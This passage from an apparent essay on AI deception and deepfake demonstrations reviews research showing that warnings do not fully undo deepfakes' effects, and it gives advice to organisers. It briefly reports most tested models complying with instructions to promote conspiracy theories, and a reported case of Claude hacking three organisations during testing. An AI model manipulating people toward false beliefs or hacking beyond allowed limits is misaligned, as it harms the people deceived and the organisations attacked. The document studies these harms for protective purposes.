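The fourth experiment gives a reason not to teach people that all AI systems will lie to them. The researchers told four leading models of the time to promote conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always tried, but GPT-5.2 tried in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory, which lowered belief in it by 14 points. Companies have since replaced these models, but the difference between them shows that the right amount of trust depends on the system.

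### Fakes that work on people who know they are fake

The reveal has to undo the fake's effects, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Psychologists call it *continued influence* when false information keeps affecting people's judgments after they accept a correction.

*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments. In the first two, participants watched a video of an invented local official admitting to taking a bribe. In the third, the video showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating a burger. The second experiment is the most informative because it included a genuine recording of an actor performing the same script. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

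| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the genuine recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

People who watched a version with the confession drowned out averaged −0.29. So even people warned about the particular video were more inclined to think the official guilty than people who never heard the confession. Across the three experiments, 129 people read a warning and agreed that the deepfake was fake, but about half of them (64) still gave its content as a reason for thinking the person guilty.

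The general warning did not make people more likely to call either video a deepfake, but it made them less convinced of the official's guilt after watching either one. The researchers therefore advise against general warnings about deepfakes. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each. Belief in the official's guilt fell more for the deepfake than for the genuine recording, although the difference was not statistically significant.

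These experiments may exaggerate the problem, because the official did not exist. The researchers acknowledge that participants had no other source of information about him and may have treated the video as a clue in a story. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) also used an invented case, but with much larger samples of 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments. In a deepfake interview, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the video's effect on people's judgment of the politician but did not remove it. About half of the effect remained even when the researchers also introduced the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The politician never appeared in the video, so a fake can harm someone it only mentions.

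Deepfakes can also harm the real politicians they depict. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters or of the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had supported them before. A fact-check made the videos even less believable but did not repair the reputations. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week.

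In a demonstration, this harm falls on someone who may never have agreed to take part. It is probably small and short-lived after a single viewing, but a clip can circulate for much longer than a week. More reassuringly, the follow-up study in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* checked 300 people and found no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories after debriefing. A full debriefing by researchers may do more than a fact-check or a label, as the corrective conversations about conspiracy theories did, but nobody appears to have compared these kinds of reveal in one experiment.

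### Alarming messages

Many demonstrations end with a warning about society as a whole. When the Deepfake Sandbox opened, Hansen said that AI would "hit society like a truck", according to CivAI's *Experts Launch New Deepfake Tool to Educate Public on AI Capabilities* (2024). CivAI's *Introducing the Deepfake Sandbox* lists the erosion of trust among the dangers, and explains that once any picture can be faked, it becomes increasingly hard to tell truth from fiction.

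That is a reasonable description of the problem, but it is also very close to the excuse that nobody can know what's true these days, which helped politicians escape written scandals in Schiff and colleagues' experiments. An audience that hears it from a trustworthy nonprofit may be readier to accept it from a politician who wants to disown a recording.

In an American experiment published in 2024, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that sweeping warnings about disinformation made people less satisfied with democracy and more supportive of strict limits on online speech. Researchers who tested only whether people could recognise fakes would miss both effects. The increased support for limits matters particularly when the audience is lawmakers, because they can write those limits into law.

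Campaigners can reply that a frightening message may be true. People often can't spot recent AI fakes by eye, and it would be wrong to hide this from lawmakers. There is less evidence about the consequences. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, notes that much of the literature is speculation about harms to society. Communicators can therefore be blunt about what AI can produce and more cautious about what it will do to democracy.

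The students' phone exhibit raises a similar problem for congressional offices. One risk MAIA describes is a flood of fake calls from constituents. Staff who take this seriously may start to doubt real constituents, particularly those who have an unusual voice or read a campaign group's script. No one has measured whether this happens, but mistaking real callers for fake ones would be a serious error in an office whose job is to listen to voters.

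### Choices for people who run demonstrations

The safest person to imitate is one who has agreed to it and is present to disown the fake. Blumenthal used his own voice, and CivAI had Lowenthal's permission. Blumenthal had his clone read ordinary opening remarks and only asked the audience to imagine it praising Vladimir Putin. It is better to leave out the damaging words, because people absorb the content of fakes even when they know they are fake. Organisers should check the software's output before showing it, since it may add something like Krietzberg's doping rumours.

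When a demonstration includes a false claim, a caption saying "this was fake" is unlikely to be enough. The most successful correction here was Costello and colleagues' second conversation, which addressed each false claim in turn. A presenter could do the same in a few minutes by stating what really happened and where the audience can confirm it. Organisers who publish a clip should also make the correction hard to cut out, for example by keeping a label on screen throughout.

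A demonstration of AI deception should show an honest system as well as a manipulative one. The audience could ask both for the same advice without knowing which is which, then say which they trust. Without that comparison, people learn only that an AI can deceive them. Organisers should also explain what instructions the manipulative system received, so that the audience does not mistake a rigged chatbot for a typical one. CivAI's *Press* page mentions a January 2026 demonstration of AI models' opinions, which reported that Grok models consistently preferred Elon Musk to Mahatma Gandhi. Comparing systems in this way gives people a reason to trust some more than others.

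People also need to know what to do when they become suspicious. DISARM included no advice on this, and participants who saw its warnings did not push back in about 40% of their messages and asked for sources or proof in only about 1%. Asking for sources would not always have been enough, because an AI can mislead people with accurate facts. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 11.5 points. It may be more useful to ask, "What is the best argument against this?" For a suspicious phone call, the best advice is still to call back on a known number, and a congressional office could offer to do this before dismissing a caller as a machine.

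Campaigners may now need to stage less than they did in 2023. CivAI's list of press coverage for August 2026 includes a Los Angeles Times report that Anthropic's Claude had hacked three organisations during testing. Campaigners can show lawmakers a real incident like this, with records they can examine, and have no false claim to correct afterwards.

Organisers could find out fairly cheaply whether their briefings work. CivAI could randomly give half of the offices that request a briefing an early date and the other half a date two months later. Shortly before the second group's briefing, staff in both groups would judge the same set of genuine and fake clips, then estimate how long it takes to clone a voice and what share of political deepfakes are meant to mislead. With about 130 people answering independently, the test could detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but in practice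 it would need rather more people because staff in the same office talk to each other.
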